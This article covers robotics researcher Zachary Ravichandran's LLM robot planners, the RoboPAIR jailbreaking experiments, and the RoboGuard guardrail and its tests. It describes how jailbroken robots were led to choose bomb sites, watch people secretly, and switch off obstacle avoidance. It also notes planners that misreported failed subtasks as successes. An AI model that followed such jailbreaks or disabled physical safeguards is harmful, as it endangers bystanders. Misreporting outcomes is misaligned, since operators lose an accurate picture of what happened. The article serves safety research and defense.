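# Zachary Ravichandran on jailbreaking LLM-controlled robots and building guardrails for them

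## Ravichandran's research and how an LLM controls a robot

Zachary Ravichandran is a robotics researcher and doctoral student in the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, where Vijay Kumar and George J. Pappas advise him. He holds a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). He builds robots that plan their actions with large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions, reason and write code in response to written instructions. He also studies how people could use such robots to cause harm and how to prevent it. His personal page lists three research directions: planning that responds to what the robot perceives, models small enough to run on the robot, and "contextual safety", which means finding the robots' weak points and building safeguards that take their surroundings into account. The *GRASP 2026 PhD Student and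 Postdoctoral Researcher Brag Sheet* (2026), which lists people who graduated or moved on during the 2025–26 academic year, does not include him, so he was most likely still working on his doctorate in the second half of 2026.

He studied electrical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, then spent five years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before coming to Penn. According to Contosta's university profile, *Designing applications to help humanity in ways both large and small*, he worked at the laboratory with pilots who had trouble finding people lost in disasters, which partly explains his interest in robots that could search for survivors and report back to rescuers. In a 2022 paper from those years, Ravichandran, Luca Carlone and others trained navigation software on scene graphs. A scene graph is a map made of nodes and links. For example, a room and a chair can each be a node, with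 a link showing that the chair is in the room. A 2020 technical report on simulated environments that connect scene understanding with task execution shares a co-author with the 2022 paper and probably comes from Lincoln Laboratory too. Graph-shaped maps have remained central to his planners.

### From a request to a moving robot

In an LLM-controlled robot, a language model chooses the actions and ordinary control software carries them out. The LLM, called the planner, receives a request in everyday language along with a semantic map, and turns the request into a sequence of robot actions. The semantic map, which some of the papers call a world model, is the robot's record of the places and objects around it, labelled by what they are and how they connect. An LLM works on text, so the software writes the map out as a list of names, coordinates and connections.

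The planner returns a few actions from a list the engineers set in advance, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. Control software then plots a path and drives the robot along it, steering around obstacles. On the way, cameras and a laser scanner detect things missing from the map. Mapping software adds them, and the planner revises its plan using the additions. The loop repeats until the planner chooses the action that ends the mission and reports to the user.

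The fixed list also prevents many bad outcomes, because a planner of this type cannot send arbitrary signals to the motors. But the planner still controls where the robot goes, what it looks at and when it stops, and much of the good or harm a mobile robot can do depends on those choices.

### SPINE

Earlier LLM planners mostly needed either a complete map or a user who spelled out each step. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), describes a planner designed to need neither. The planner accepts requests that state a concern without specifying the task, and it starts from a map with gaps and mistakes, such as one based on an outdated satellite image.

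The map's nodes are either regions, which are points the robot can drive to, or objects, such as a car or a dock. A link between two regions means a clear path joins them, while a link between an object and a region means the robot can see the object from that region. The planner has eight actions. It uses four to move the robot and extend the map, and the other four to inspect an object, set what the object detector looks for, ask the user a question, and deliver the final answer.

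One of the test requests was "Communications are down, why?" The starting map shows two radio towers among cabins, trucks and light poles, with no known path from the robot to either tower. In each round, the LLM must write down its main goal, the relevant part of the map and its reasoning before it writes a plan. The robot executes only the first action of the plan before the next update arrives. In a successful run, the LLM links communications to the radio towers and makes them its targets. The robot drives to the edge of the mapped area and explores until it finds a way to the first tower. The LLM then calls the inspection action with a question that it words itself, such as whether the tower is damaged. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, answers from the camera image. The robot does the same at the second tower, and the LLM reports the findings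 to the user.

LLMs also invent things, including paths that do not exist, so SPINE has a second component, a validator, that checks each plan before the robot moves. The plan must use the listed actions correctly, and any destination must be reachable on the current map. If the plan sends the robot into unmapped ground, the robot advances only as far as it finds free space. When a plan fails, the validator returns a specific error and the LLM tries again, up to a limit, after which the software returns the problem to the user.

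Ravichandran and colleagues compared SPINE with two alternatives. In one, a person gave the robot step-by-step instructions. In the other, the robot mapped the whole site before planning. The simulated site covered more than 40,000 square metres, and the real one, an office park, covered more than 20,000.

| Setting | Method | Success | Time | Distance | User interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
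| Simulation | SPINE | 94.3% | 537 s | 312 m | 1 |
| Simulation | Full map first | 100% | 1,245 s | 677 m | 1 |
| Simulation | Step-by-step instructions | 100% | 523 s | 292 m | 4 |
| Real robot | SPINE | 100% | 1,126 s | 224 m | 1 |
| Real robot | Full map first | 100% | 3,701 s | 571 m | 1 |
| Real robot | Step-by-step instructions | 100% | 1,035 s | 202 m | 5 |

Given one vague sentence, the planner did about as well as a robot with a person directing every step. The researchers ran each mission only one to three times, so the gaps of a few percentage points mean little, but the time saved over full mapping is too large to put down to chance. The shortfall in simulation came from the radio-tower mission, where in some runs the planner found the first tower damaged and declared the job done without visiting the second. In a separate test, the researchers deleted more and more of the starting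 map and found that the validator mattered most when the map was least complete. The validator's protection was limited because the laser scanner could not detect anything closer than about a metre, and a person had to take over when the robot tried to drive through an obstacle inside that range.

### Drones, smaller models and mixed teams

SPINE controlled one robot and reached its LLM over the internet. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) added a drone to scout for the ground robot. The planner on the ground robot identifies objects relevant to the mission and sends the list to the drone. The drone maps roads and those objects from above, then flies back into radio range to deliver the map, which is about 40 kilobytes after ten minutes.

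In the main comparison, the user asked the team to respond to a chemical spill 100 metres away, without telling it to look for barrels or people. The ground robot alone, with no map, failed in all three attempts. It succeeded in five of six attempts with the drone, and in all three with a full map from satellite images. These results show that the LLM depended on outside help because it was poor at exploring unknown ground over any distance.

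The same team tried five other requests with the ground robot and a partial map, and nine of eleven runs succeeded. Both failures came on the longest mission, which was about 1,200 metres. Windblown leaves interfered with the laser scanner in one run, and the robot lost its radio link to the LLM in the other. In two longer demonstrations with the drone, the ground robot was in autonomous mode for 90% and 93% of the time, though an operator exchanged about twenty messages with it in each, and a safety driver stepped in for buses, potholes and kerbs.

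A robot that runs its language model on board does not need a network connection to reach it. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), describes PRISM, a method for producing such a model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. PRISM does not require people to label data or build a simulator. It first has OpenAI's GPT-4o generate environments and matching tasks as text. It then hides part of each environment's map and runs the existing planner, also using GPT-4o, on the task, revealing the hidden parts when the robot's actions would have uncovered them. PRISM discards runs that never finish and uses the remaining records, 3,200 of them for SPINE, to train Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters,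 to predict the large model's next action.

On SPINE's missions, the small model's success rate rose from 13.5% to 92.0%, compared with 98.1% for GPT-4o. The researchers did the same with two planners from other groups. On SayCan, which directs a simulated robot arm, the small model's rate rose from 10% to 50%, the same as GPT-4o's. On LLM-Planner, which does simulated household chores, it rose from 1.8% to 15.5%, compared with 16.5% for GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of "over 93%" is therefore the small model's success rate as a share of GPT-4o's, and both models fail at more than 80% of the household chores.

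The distilled model needs less than five gigabytes of memory. Its response time was within 0.2 seconds of GPT-4o's average over a good wired connection, and it was more than a second faster than GPT-4o when the researchers added delays like those of a satellite link. Its weakest results on SPINE came when the request was vague and the robot also had to explore, where it scored 75% against GPT-4o's 83.3%.

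*Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to teams of up to four different robots: two wheeled, one four-legged and one drone. In the system, called SPINE-HT, the LLM breaks a request into subtasks and marks which must wait for others. A validator like SPINE's checks that each subtask is feasible. A conventional optimisation program then assigns the subtasks to keep total travel distance low, with a penalty large enough to rule out any robot that lacks the right sensors or cannot cross the terrain. The robots' findings go back to the LLM, which updates the subtasks.

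In 24 simulated missions of three types, SPINE-HT succeeded in 100%, 75% and 100% of cases, while COHERENT, an earlier LLM planner for mixed teams, succeeded in 37.5%, 37.5% and 50%. SPINE-HT also succeeded in 87.5% of 16 real missions. When the researchers cut off the feedback in a smaller test, it completed none of six missions. In one failure, the LLM proposed an impossible route, the validator blocked it, and the mission ended because the LLM could find no workable replacement. In another, a robot failed at its subtask, and the LLM misread the report and announced success. The validator could catch the impossible route because that error concerned paths and maps, but it had no means of catching the misread report. Ravichandran and colleagues call checking subtasks against the mission's goals an open research topic.

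### Funding

Military and civilian agencies both pay for this research. All four planning papers acknowledge the NSF and the US Army Research Laboratory's programme on Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST). Carlos Nieto-Granda, an Army Research Laboratory scientist, co-wrote the two papers on robot teams. Cladera and colleagues also list an agricultural research grant and the chip maker Nvidia, and thank two people for help with field experiments at the US Military Academy at West Point. For the safety paper *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) joined DCIST and the NSF in funding the work, through its SAFRON grant. Ravichandran again acknowledges his NSF fellowship in his latest safety paper, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*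 (2026).

### Why the planning work raises a safety question

Given only a user's concern, each of these planners works out the targets, the route and the questions to ask on arrival. In one of the air-ground team's missions, the user mentioned activity near some red houses and told the robot to check. The robot drove there, found several people and reported them. This ability would help a malicious user, such as a burglar, as much as it would help a rescuer or a security guard.

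Developers usually guard against misuse of an LLM through alignment, which means training the model to behave in line with human values, for example by refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that alignment training deals mainly with text, whereas the harm in a robot's action depends on the setting. An instruction to drive to a certain spot gives a model no grounds for refusal unless the model also accounts for who or what is there.

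SPINE's validator does not close this gap, although the paper describes it as checking plans for safety. It receives the proposed actions and the map but never the request, so it can check whether a plan is possible but not what the plan is for. A plan to park the robot across an emergency exit would pass if a clear path led there. A smaller model does not help either. Ravichandran and colleagues write of the distilled planners, "We anticipate that PRISM inherits these safety vulnerabilities", though they did not test this. Running the planner on the robot also bypasses any filter that a cloud provider applies to incoming requests.

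Ravichandran had by then co-written the 2024 study that tried jailbreaks on robots. When he later tested RoboGuard, his first guardrail, he used SPINE as the planner under attack. His advisers now treat planning and safety as one project. In *Grounded Generative Intelligence for Safe and Efficient Physical AI*, Pappas, Hassani and Kumar propose putting a distilled planner on the robot, along with a module that turns written safety rules into constraints for the current scene. They also propose checking the robot's actions against those constraints as new sensor data arrive.

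## The claim that jailbroken robots can cause physical harm

Ravichandran's guardrail research rests on the claim that a person can talk an LLM-controlled robot into actions that could injure someone. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiments behind this claim in October of that year. Eighteen months later, the same researchers and four others returned to the argument in *Science Robotics*. Their paper, *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), called for safeguards that take a robot's surroundings into account.

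### Why a robot differs from a chatbot

A jailbroken chatbot produces text, and a person still has to act on it. Robey adds in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, his account of the study, that an internet search would turn up most of what jailbreaks get out of chatbots. A robot acts on the LLM's choices without a person in between, and the damage may be permanent. Vijay Kumar, one of Ravichandran's advisers, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that online guardrails are not sufficient for actions with "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects".

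The rest of the argument is that the harm in most robot commands depends on context, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful in any setting. "Walk forward" is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous when someone is standing in the way. Robey and colleagues point out that even an order to deliver a bomb is harmful only if the robot has a bomb on its back. In 2026, George Pappas gave the example of pouring hot water, which is fine when the water goes into a mug but injures someone when it lands on a hand. Barez, who co-wrote the *Science Robotics* article, makes the same point with a kettle in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), because the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are identical in both cases.

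Ravichandran and his co-authors apply this to whole buildings in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, noting that a robot may need to cross a hallway differently when the hallway is crowded or during an emergency. He said in 2026 that "even reasonable instructions can lead to harm", and if so, chatbot refusals will not carry over to robots.

LLMs that operate software can also take irreversible actions, such as deleting records, and Robey and colleagues describe robots as a physical form of these software agents. A chatbot may also need context, because whether it should answer a question can depend on who is asking. Robots differ mainly in that the information they need is usually in their surroundings, which a model has to perceive and understand before it can judge a command.

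That leaves two ways for a robot to cause harm. A clever prompt may get its model to comply with a request it has identified as harmful, or the model may fail to detect that an ordinary request is dangerous in that particular room. Better refusal training might block clever prompts, but it would not help a model detect a person in the robot's path. The 2024 experiments dealt mostly with clever prompts.

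### The 2024 experiments

RoboPAIR, the researchers' attack program, is an automated search in which language models propose prompts and score the results. The researchers adapted it from PAIR, a method for jailbreaking chatbots, so that the robot can execute the output.

The researchers tried it on three systems. Dolphins, from NVIDIA, is an openly available driving model that takes a short video clip and text and replies in text. The Jackal is a small wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, which they tested with a GPT-4o planner that worked from a partial map, much as SPINE does. The Go2 is a robot dog from Unitree Robotics that sold for as little as $3,500 and took spoken requests through an LLM, which the researchers believed to be GPT-3.5. They had full access to Dolphins, partial access to the Jackal and, at first, only the voice interface of the Go2.

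For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful tasks and ran every attack five times on each task. The driving tasks included hitting pedestrians, driving off a bridge and running a red light. The Jackal and the Go2 had the same seven tasks: finding a harmful place to detonate a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people, and colliding with someone. Two human experts checked the outcomes. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 35.

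| System | Direct request | Two fixed prompts | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins driving model | 5 | 35 and 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 and 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 and 31 | 17 | 35 |

Direct requests succeeded in nine of 105 trials, and in five of those nine the driving model complied with a request to ignore a stop sign. RoboPAIR succeeded every time. PAIR failed on the Jackal largely because the resulting plans misused the robot's commands, so its low scores are not good evidence that the robots were resistant to it.

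The fixed prompts, which the researchers wrote by hand, did nearly as well as the automated search. Robey and colleagues therefore questioned whether a program like RoboPAIR was necessary, and concluded that LLM-controlled robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That conclusion is too strong for their data. The systems refused openly harmful requests more than nine times out of ten, so some safety training had carried over, but anyone could usually get past it by rewording the request.

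The 100% figure also covers only a few situations. Each set of 35 trials repeats seven tasks five times, and the researchers chose the tasks. The result shows that these three systems were easy to jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks would succeed on robots in general.

### How close the robots came to harm

The researchers defined a successful jailbreak differently for each system. For Dolphins, it meant getting the model to write a plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it. The model responded to clips from a public collection of driving videos and controlled no vehicle, so the researchers could not test whether a car's other systems would have braked.

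The Jackal had to take actions that served the harmful goal. In the published bomb example, it consulted its map, inspected a person sitting at a desk and recommended that spot. An attacker would get information that the robot had gathered on site, which is closer to what a jailbroken chatbot provides than the general argument suggests. The jailbroken planner also produced ideas unprompted, such as using desks and chairs as weapons.

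The Go2 had to carry out the requested action physically. In the published "bomb delivery", it walked one metre and sat down. The test shows that the model would follow a command with that stated purpose, but not that it could plan or complete an attack.

The collision task on the Go2 comes closest to real physical danger. The robot's LLM had access to a command that switched off obstacle avoidance. Once jailbroken, the robot used that command and would then walk into anything in its path. This supports the researchers' warning better than any of the bomb scenarios because a prompt disabled a physical safeguard. The manufacturer could simply remove the LLM's access to that command, without improving the model's alignment.

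Robey and colleagues saw no "truly catastrophic risk" yet. They wrote that all three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to cause harm without targeted prompting in specific settings, and that attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access to the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that methods like RoboPAIR need a lot of computing power and significant access to the target model. This objection applies less to the fixed prompts, which involved no search.

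The need for physical access may also protect robots less than it once did. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a security researcher taking over a Unitree humanoid, which then rushed at a reporter. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, Chinese developers have also taken control of robots over wireless links. But an intruder who controls the motors doesn't need to jailbreak the language model, so these are mainly failures of ordinary computer security. The Shawshank benchmark, described in the 2026 review *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, is more relevant to LLMs. It tests whether cues in a robot's surroundings can trigger hazardous behaviour without a malicious instruction. An attacker using such cues would still need access to the room.

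Robots can injure people without any attack. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) records that a humanoid in Chengdu collided with an elderly spectator and injured them because of a malfunction. The case supports the premise that a misdirected robot can hurt a bystander, but it is not evidence about jailbreaks.

### Tests on newer models

The 2024 experiments used LLMs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated them on a newer commercial robot, so the evidence on whether the weakness persists comes from simulators, written planning problems and laboratory robot arms.

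The closest thing to a repeat is *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave a simulated household robot 300 unsafe instructions, covering risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and disguised them with five attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the harm had occurred in the simulator by the end. With a GPT-4o planner and no guardrail, RoboPAIR led to completed harm in about 50% of episodes. The other four attacks ranged from 32% to 55%. The highest figure came from a fixed template, which fits the 2024 finding that an attacker hardly needs an automated search.

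The tasks were more varied, and the planner could accept a harmful instruction and then fail to carry it out, so the drop from 100% to about 50% does not mean that GPT-4o had become safer. The drop shows how much a success rate depends on whether researchers count the harmful instructions a planner accepts or only those it carries out. The second count is the better measure of physical harm. Wang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with DeepSeek-V3.2, a more recent model.

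Other researchers have tested whether models can identify danger when no attacker is involved. For *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,279 planning problems in a formal language. In one, the user asks a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but puts the child at risk, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The problem doesn't state which actions are dangerous, so the model has to infer this. A program checks every step of the model's plan against fixed rules, so the test doesn't rely on another LLM to evaluate safety.

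Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the harder problems, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best of the 23 models, but nearly one in five of its working plans was dangerous. Just over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans were dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each model's planning ability and its awareness of danger separately. Awareness was the share of problems in which the model avoided the hazard, whether or not its plan worked. The share of problems a model solved safely was very close to the product of the two scores. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to planning ability but only 4.5 to awareness, so larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked. Three commercial reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on awareness,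 compared with 38% to 57% for the open models, so some form of training seems to improve it.

These results are better evidence for the argument about context than the 2024 attacks, because no one was trying to deceive the models. They are not rates of injury, because the dangers include oversalting a dish and interrupting a church service, and the models worked from written descriptions with no robot involved. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) also reports that every LLM tested for robot use failed critical safety checks.

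Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate planner. Ravichandran co-wrote a 2025 study, led by Eliot Krzysztof Jones, that applied text jailbreaks to such models.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested such models with plain requests. They built pairs of tasks that require almost the same movement, one safe and one unsafe, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. If a robot does the safe task but not the unsafe one, that probably isn't because it is clumsy. Chen and colleagues trained four models on safe demonstrations alone. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones.

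The pattern held on a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards and 100 trials per instruction. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the rates were 89% for safe instructions and 82% for unsafe ones. The model showed almost no tendency to avoid unsafe tasks, and it mostly failed at them in the same ways it failed at safe ones.

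Chen and colleagues then added examples of the robot refusing. Completion of unsafe tasks on the real arm fell to 0.4%, while completion of safe tasks stayed at 47.4%. This suggests that robots can learn to refuse, but the refusal examples came from the same set of scenarios as the test. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike. Ravichandran and his co-authors worry most about these cases because the danger depends on a small detail of the scene.

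### Disclosure, press coverage and the decision to publish

Before releasing the 2024 study, the researchers sent their findings and a draft to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree, and to leading AI companies. They later thanked representatives of all three manufacturers for discussing the work with them. Wojcik (2024) adds in the university's press release, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, that Penn was working with the companies on safety testing. None of the three manufacturers replied when Choi asked for comment for the *IEEE Spectrum* article *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, and none appears to have announced a fix.

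*Wired* also covered the study. Some of the publicity went beyond what the experiments showed. In November 2024, OODA Loop repeated a headline about researchers jailbreaking robots "to run over pedestrians", although the driving model, Dolphins, had only written plans about recorded video. Wojcik wrote that the robots could be "hacked" and called Dolphins a simulator. Choi described robot dogs hunting for places to detonate bombs, and in 2026 Barez wrote that a commercial robot dog had picked out crowds as targets. In the 2024 paper, the robot in the published example of choosing a target is the wheeled Jackal, and in the dog's bomb example the dog walks a short distance and sits. Robey and colleagues also called RoboPAIR the first algorithm for jailbreaking LLM-controlled robots, whereas *Vision-Language-Action Safety* credits the BadRobot attack with establishing the first systematic approach.

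Outside experts mostly accepted the warning. Amin Karbasi of Yale University and the security company Robust Intelligence told Choi that LLM-controlled robots could pose a serious, tangible threat. Hakki Sevil of the University of West Florida saw the results as a reason for people to keep overseeing robots wherever safety matters. Choi also reports that the researchers were not calling for an end to LLMs in robotics, and cites Ravichandran as saying they use LLMs themselves to plan inspection and disaster-response missions.

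Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson make a different criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that this line of research is too narrow. They say most work on robot security concentrates on unreliable systems and deliberate misuse, and so on failed tasks and immediate injuries. They expect capable models in general-purpose bodies, such as humanoids, to create risks closer to the existential ones that AI safety researchers discuss. The 2024 experiments have little bearing on that prediction because a person supplied the harmful goal in each of them.

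Publishing an attack method might help someone cause harm, and Robey and colleagues acknowledged that this worry is perhaps stronger for robots than for chatbots. They argued that the need for physical access and the robots' limited abilities kept the immediate danger low, and that it was better to find weaknesses before robots became more capable. They also pointed to chatbots and image recognition, where researchers had used published attacks to build stronger defences.

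Robots may be harder to protect than chatbots, which weakens the comparison between them. A company that runs a chatbot can retrain its model or filter requests centrally. Robot makers often rent a model from another company, and Robey and colleagues doubted that the makers could retrain it. Robey also wrote that it was unclear how anyone could add a defence to a closed product such as the Go2. Owners of robots already on sale could therefore remain exposed long after publication.

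The study did lead to work on defences, as its authors had hoped. Ravichandran and Robey released RoboGuard in March 2025 and tested it against RoboPAIR. By October 2026, Wang and colleagues were using RoboPAIR as one of their standard attacks to compare guardrails from several research groups.

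## The claim that a separate guardrail can stop harmful plans

Ravichandran defends against jailbreaks by leaving the planner unchanged and checking its plans from outside. RoboGuard does this with a second LLM and a program that tests plans against formal rules. Ravichandran and colleagues released a preprint in 2025 and published the final version in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026. They report in the journal version that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans "from over 92% to below 3%" without blocking safe ones.

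The researchers set four requirements for a guardrail: it should prevent harm in any surroundings, work with any LLM planner, not interfere with safe tasks, and need little computation. The second requirement would let robot makers protect a rented model that they cannot retrain.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Before the robot starts work, its designer writes a few general rules in plain English. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The second LLM receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and the current semantic map, then works out what the rules mean in that place.

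Ravichandran and colleagues call this the "root-of-trust" LLM, after the computer-security term for a component that other protections depend on. It never sees the user's request. Jailbreaks work through the wording of a request, so an attacker has no direct way to manipulate this LLM.

The LLM writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Four symbols are enough to follow the examples: `G` means "at every step", `F` means "at some point from then on", `!` means "not", and an arrow means "if, then". One of the paper's examples has a person, a drill and a doorway on the map. In simplified notation, two of the resulting constraints are:

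- `G(!goto(person))`: never go to the person.
- `G(goto(doorway) → F(!goto(doorway)))`: if you enter the doorway, leave it afterwards.

The LLM has to give its reasoning for each constraint, and it is instructed to write as many constraints as safety requires without being too conservative.

The next stage uses no LLM. A program called a model checker converts the constraints into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each action in the plan leads from one state to another. Going to the person leads to a state in which the plan fails, whatever actions follow. Entering the doorway leads to a state that is acceptable only if the robot later leaves, so a plan that ends with the robot entering the doorway fails. SPINE's validator would accept that plan, because it checks only whether the robot can reach the doorway.

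RoboGuard repeats the process as the map changes. In one test, the researchers told a Jackal to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the approach.

A plan that passes goes ahead unchanged. The paper is less clear about what happens to a plan that fails. The abstract refers to "minimally violating user preferences", and the project page describes a plan that follows those preferences as far as safety allows. But the published algorithm discards the whole plan if any part of it breaks a constraint, and returns the safety constraints instead. A user whose ten-step request contains one unsafe step loses the other nine as well, unless the planner tries again. This does not weaken the protection against harm, but it is closer to a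 refusal than to a minimal change.

### What the guarantee covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage enforces the constraints correctly, so any remaining failure must come from the constraints themselves. The proof does not cover whether the LLM wrote the right ones. In the experiments, the LLM missed constraints that involved a complicated order of events or an object with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can be a weapon as well as a tool.

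In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues described an earlier system, a temporal-logic module they developed at Brown University in 2023. A person states a constraint in English, such as having to enter the living room before the bathroom. An LLM translates it into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formula. The module then blocks any action that would break the constraint and returns an explanation to the planner, which tries again.

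In a simulated home, the robot obeyed every constraint when experts had checked the formulas. Without that check, it obeyed them all in 84% of runs in one set of tasks and 94% in another. Putting the constraints in the planner's prompt instead gave rates of only 54% to 62%. On a real Spot robot dog with up to ten constraints, the module again scored 100%, compared with 34% for constraints in the prompt.

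Yang and colleagues tested no attacks. Their constraints referred to particular rooms and objects, so somebody would have to write and check a new set for each building. RoboGuard removes that work and can respond when a person appears in the middle of a mission, but it gives up the expert's check, which raised the Brown system from 84% and 94% to 100%. An expert could hardly approve new constraints every time a moving robot updated its map.

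RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. If the robot's object detector misses a person, that person won't be on the map the LLM uses to write constraints, and the model checker will approve a plan to drive through the spot where they are standing. Shielding the LLM from the user's prompt does not prevent this. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say it requires separate safeguards for perception. CORE, Ravichandran's later guardrail, addresses part of the problem by reasoning from camera images instead of a map made in advance.

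RoboGuard's constraints are also limited because they refer to the planner's commands, and `goto` is the same command whether the robot approaches someone gently or rams them. The paper's example constraint would stop an attacker, but also a rescue robot trying to reach a casualty. Ravichandran and his coauthors accept that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on how the robot moves, but reply that RoboGuard's design would work with another formal language.

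### The researchers' own tests

For the main experiment, the researchers used SPINE with GPT-4o as the planner and another copy of GPT-4o as RoboGuard's LLM. They took the seven harmful tasks from the 2024 jailbreaking study and wrote each in ten ways, which gave 70 prompts. They tested every prompt on maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor site, for 210 trials per attack. The maps came from real places, with objects and regions added or removed at random. No robot moved in this part of the study.

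The table gives the share of trials in which the harmful behaviour got through, as reported in the journal version. RoboPAIR is the automated attack from the 2024 study.

| Attack | What the attacker could see | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | Nothing | 92.3% | 2.3% |
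| RoboPAIR on the guarded robot | RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR on the guarded robot | Decisions and map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR on the guarded robot | Decisions and constraints | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR on the guarded robot | All of these | – | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% is far too large to be due to chance. The tests in the last four rows were harder because the attacker could adapt to the guardrail. The researchers told the attacking LLM that inventing a new fictional scenario would not work and that it should look for parts of the map that RoboGuard had not flagged. Even with full information, it succeeded only about 5% of the time.

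However, the attacker had only five rounds per prompt and could read the map but not alter it. Ravichandran and colleagues say the system may still be vulnerable to a strong adaptive attacker.

They also tested how much the LLM's step-by-step reasoning contributed. On the office-building maps, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of trials against the full system and 12.8% when the LLM wrote constraints without reasoning first. Making the LLM's output more random raised the second figure to 25.7% but left the first unchanged. The guardrail's reliability therefore depends heavily on how well one model reasons, and a robot maker that used a weaker model to save money could lose much of the protection.

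The researchers then put RoboGuard on a real Jackal and tried 35 harmful prompts, five wordings of each task. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without the guardrail and never with it. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks.

Zero successful attacks in 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, even if the trials were independent, and five wordings of the same task are not fully independent. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that RoboGuard did better on the real robot because they could create harder situations in simulation. They may be right, but a guardrail that failed 2.3% of the time would still complete 35 trials without a failure more than 40% of the time.

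The safe tasks were easy and included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer. None required the robot to approach a person, so perfect scores on them do not measure how often RoboGuard would block useful work around people.

A supplementary experiment came closer to this question by changing the rules. For a disaster-response robot, which has to find and assess casualties, the researchers replaced the usual rules with two others: do not obstruct first responders, and avoid hazardous areas. For a construction robot, they kept the rules on privacy and harm but dropped the one on hazardous areas. Across the two settings, RoboGuard let through only one unsafe plan, and the robots completed all the safe tasks. This supports the claim that designers can adapt RoboGuard to different jobs. But the disaster robot had no rule against harming people, and the researchers did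 not test whether it could be made to hit someone, so the experiment does not show whether RoboGuard can let a robot approach a casualty while preventing it from injuring them.

### Tests by other researchers

Two groups have since compared RoboGuard with other guardrails, and both got much worse results than its creators did.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard on hazardous and ambiguous commands without any jailbreaks. RoboGuard authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands and accepted only 62 of 83 safe ones. In a household simulator, it let through 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. It missed every case where the danger came from missing information or from the state of the room after the robot had finished. One of the paper's examples of missing information is a request to bring someone a bottle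 when the robot hasn't been told what is in it.

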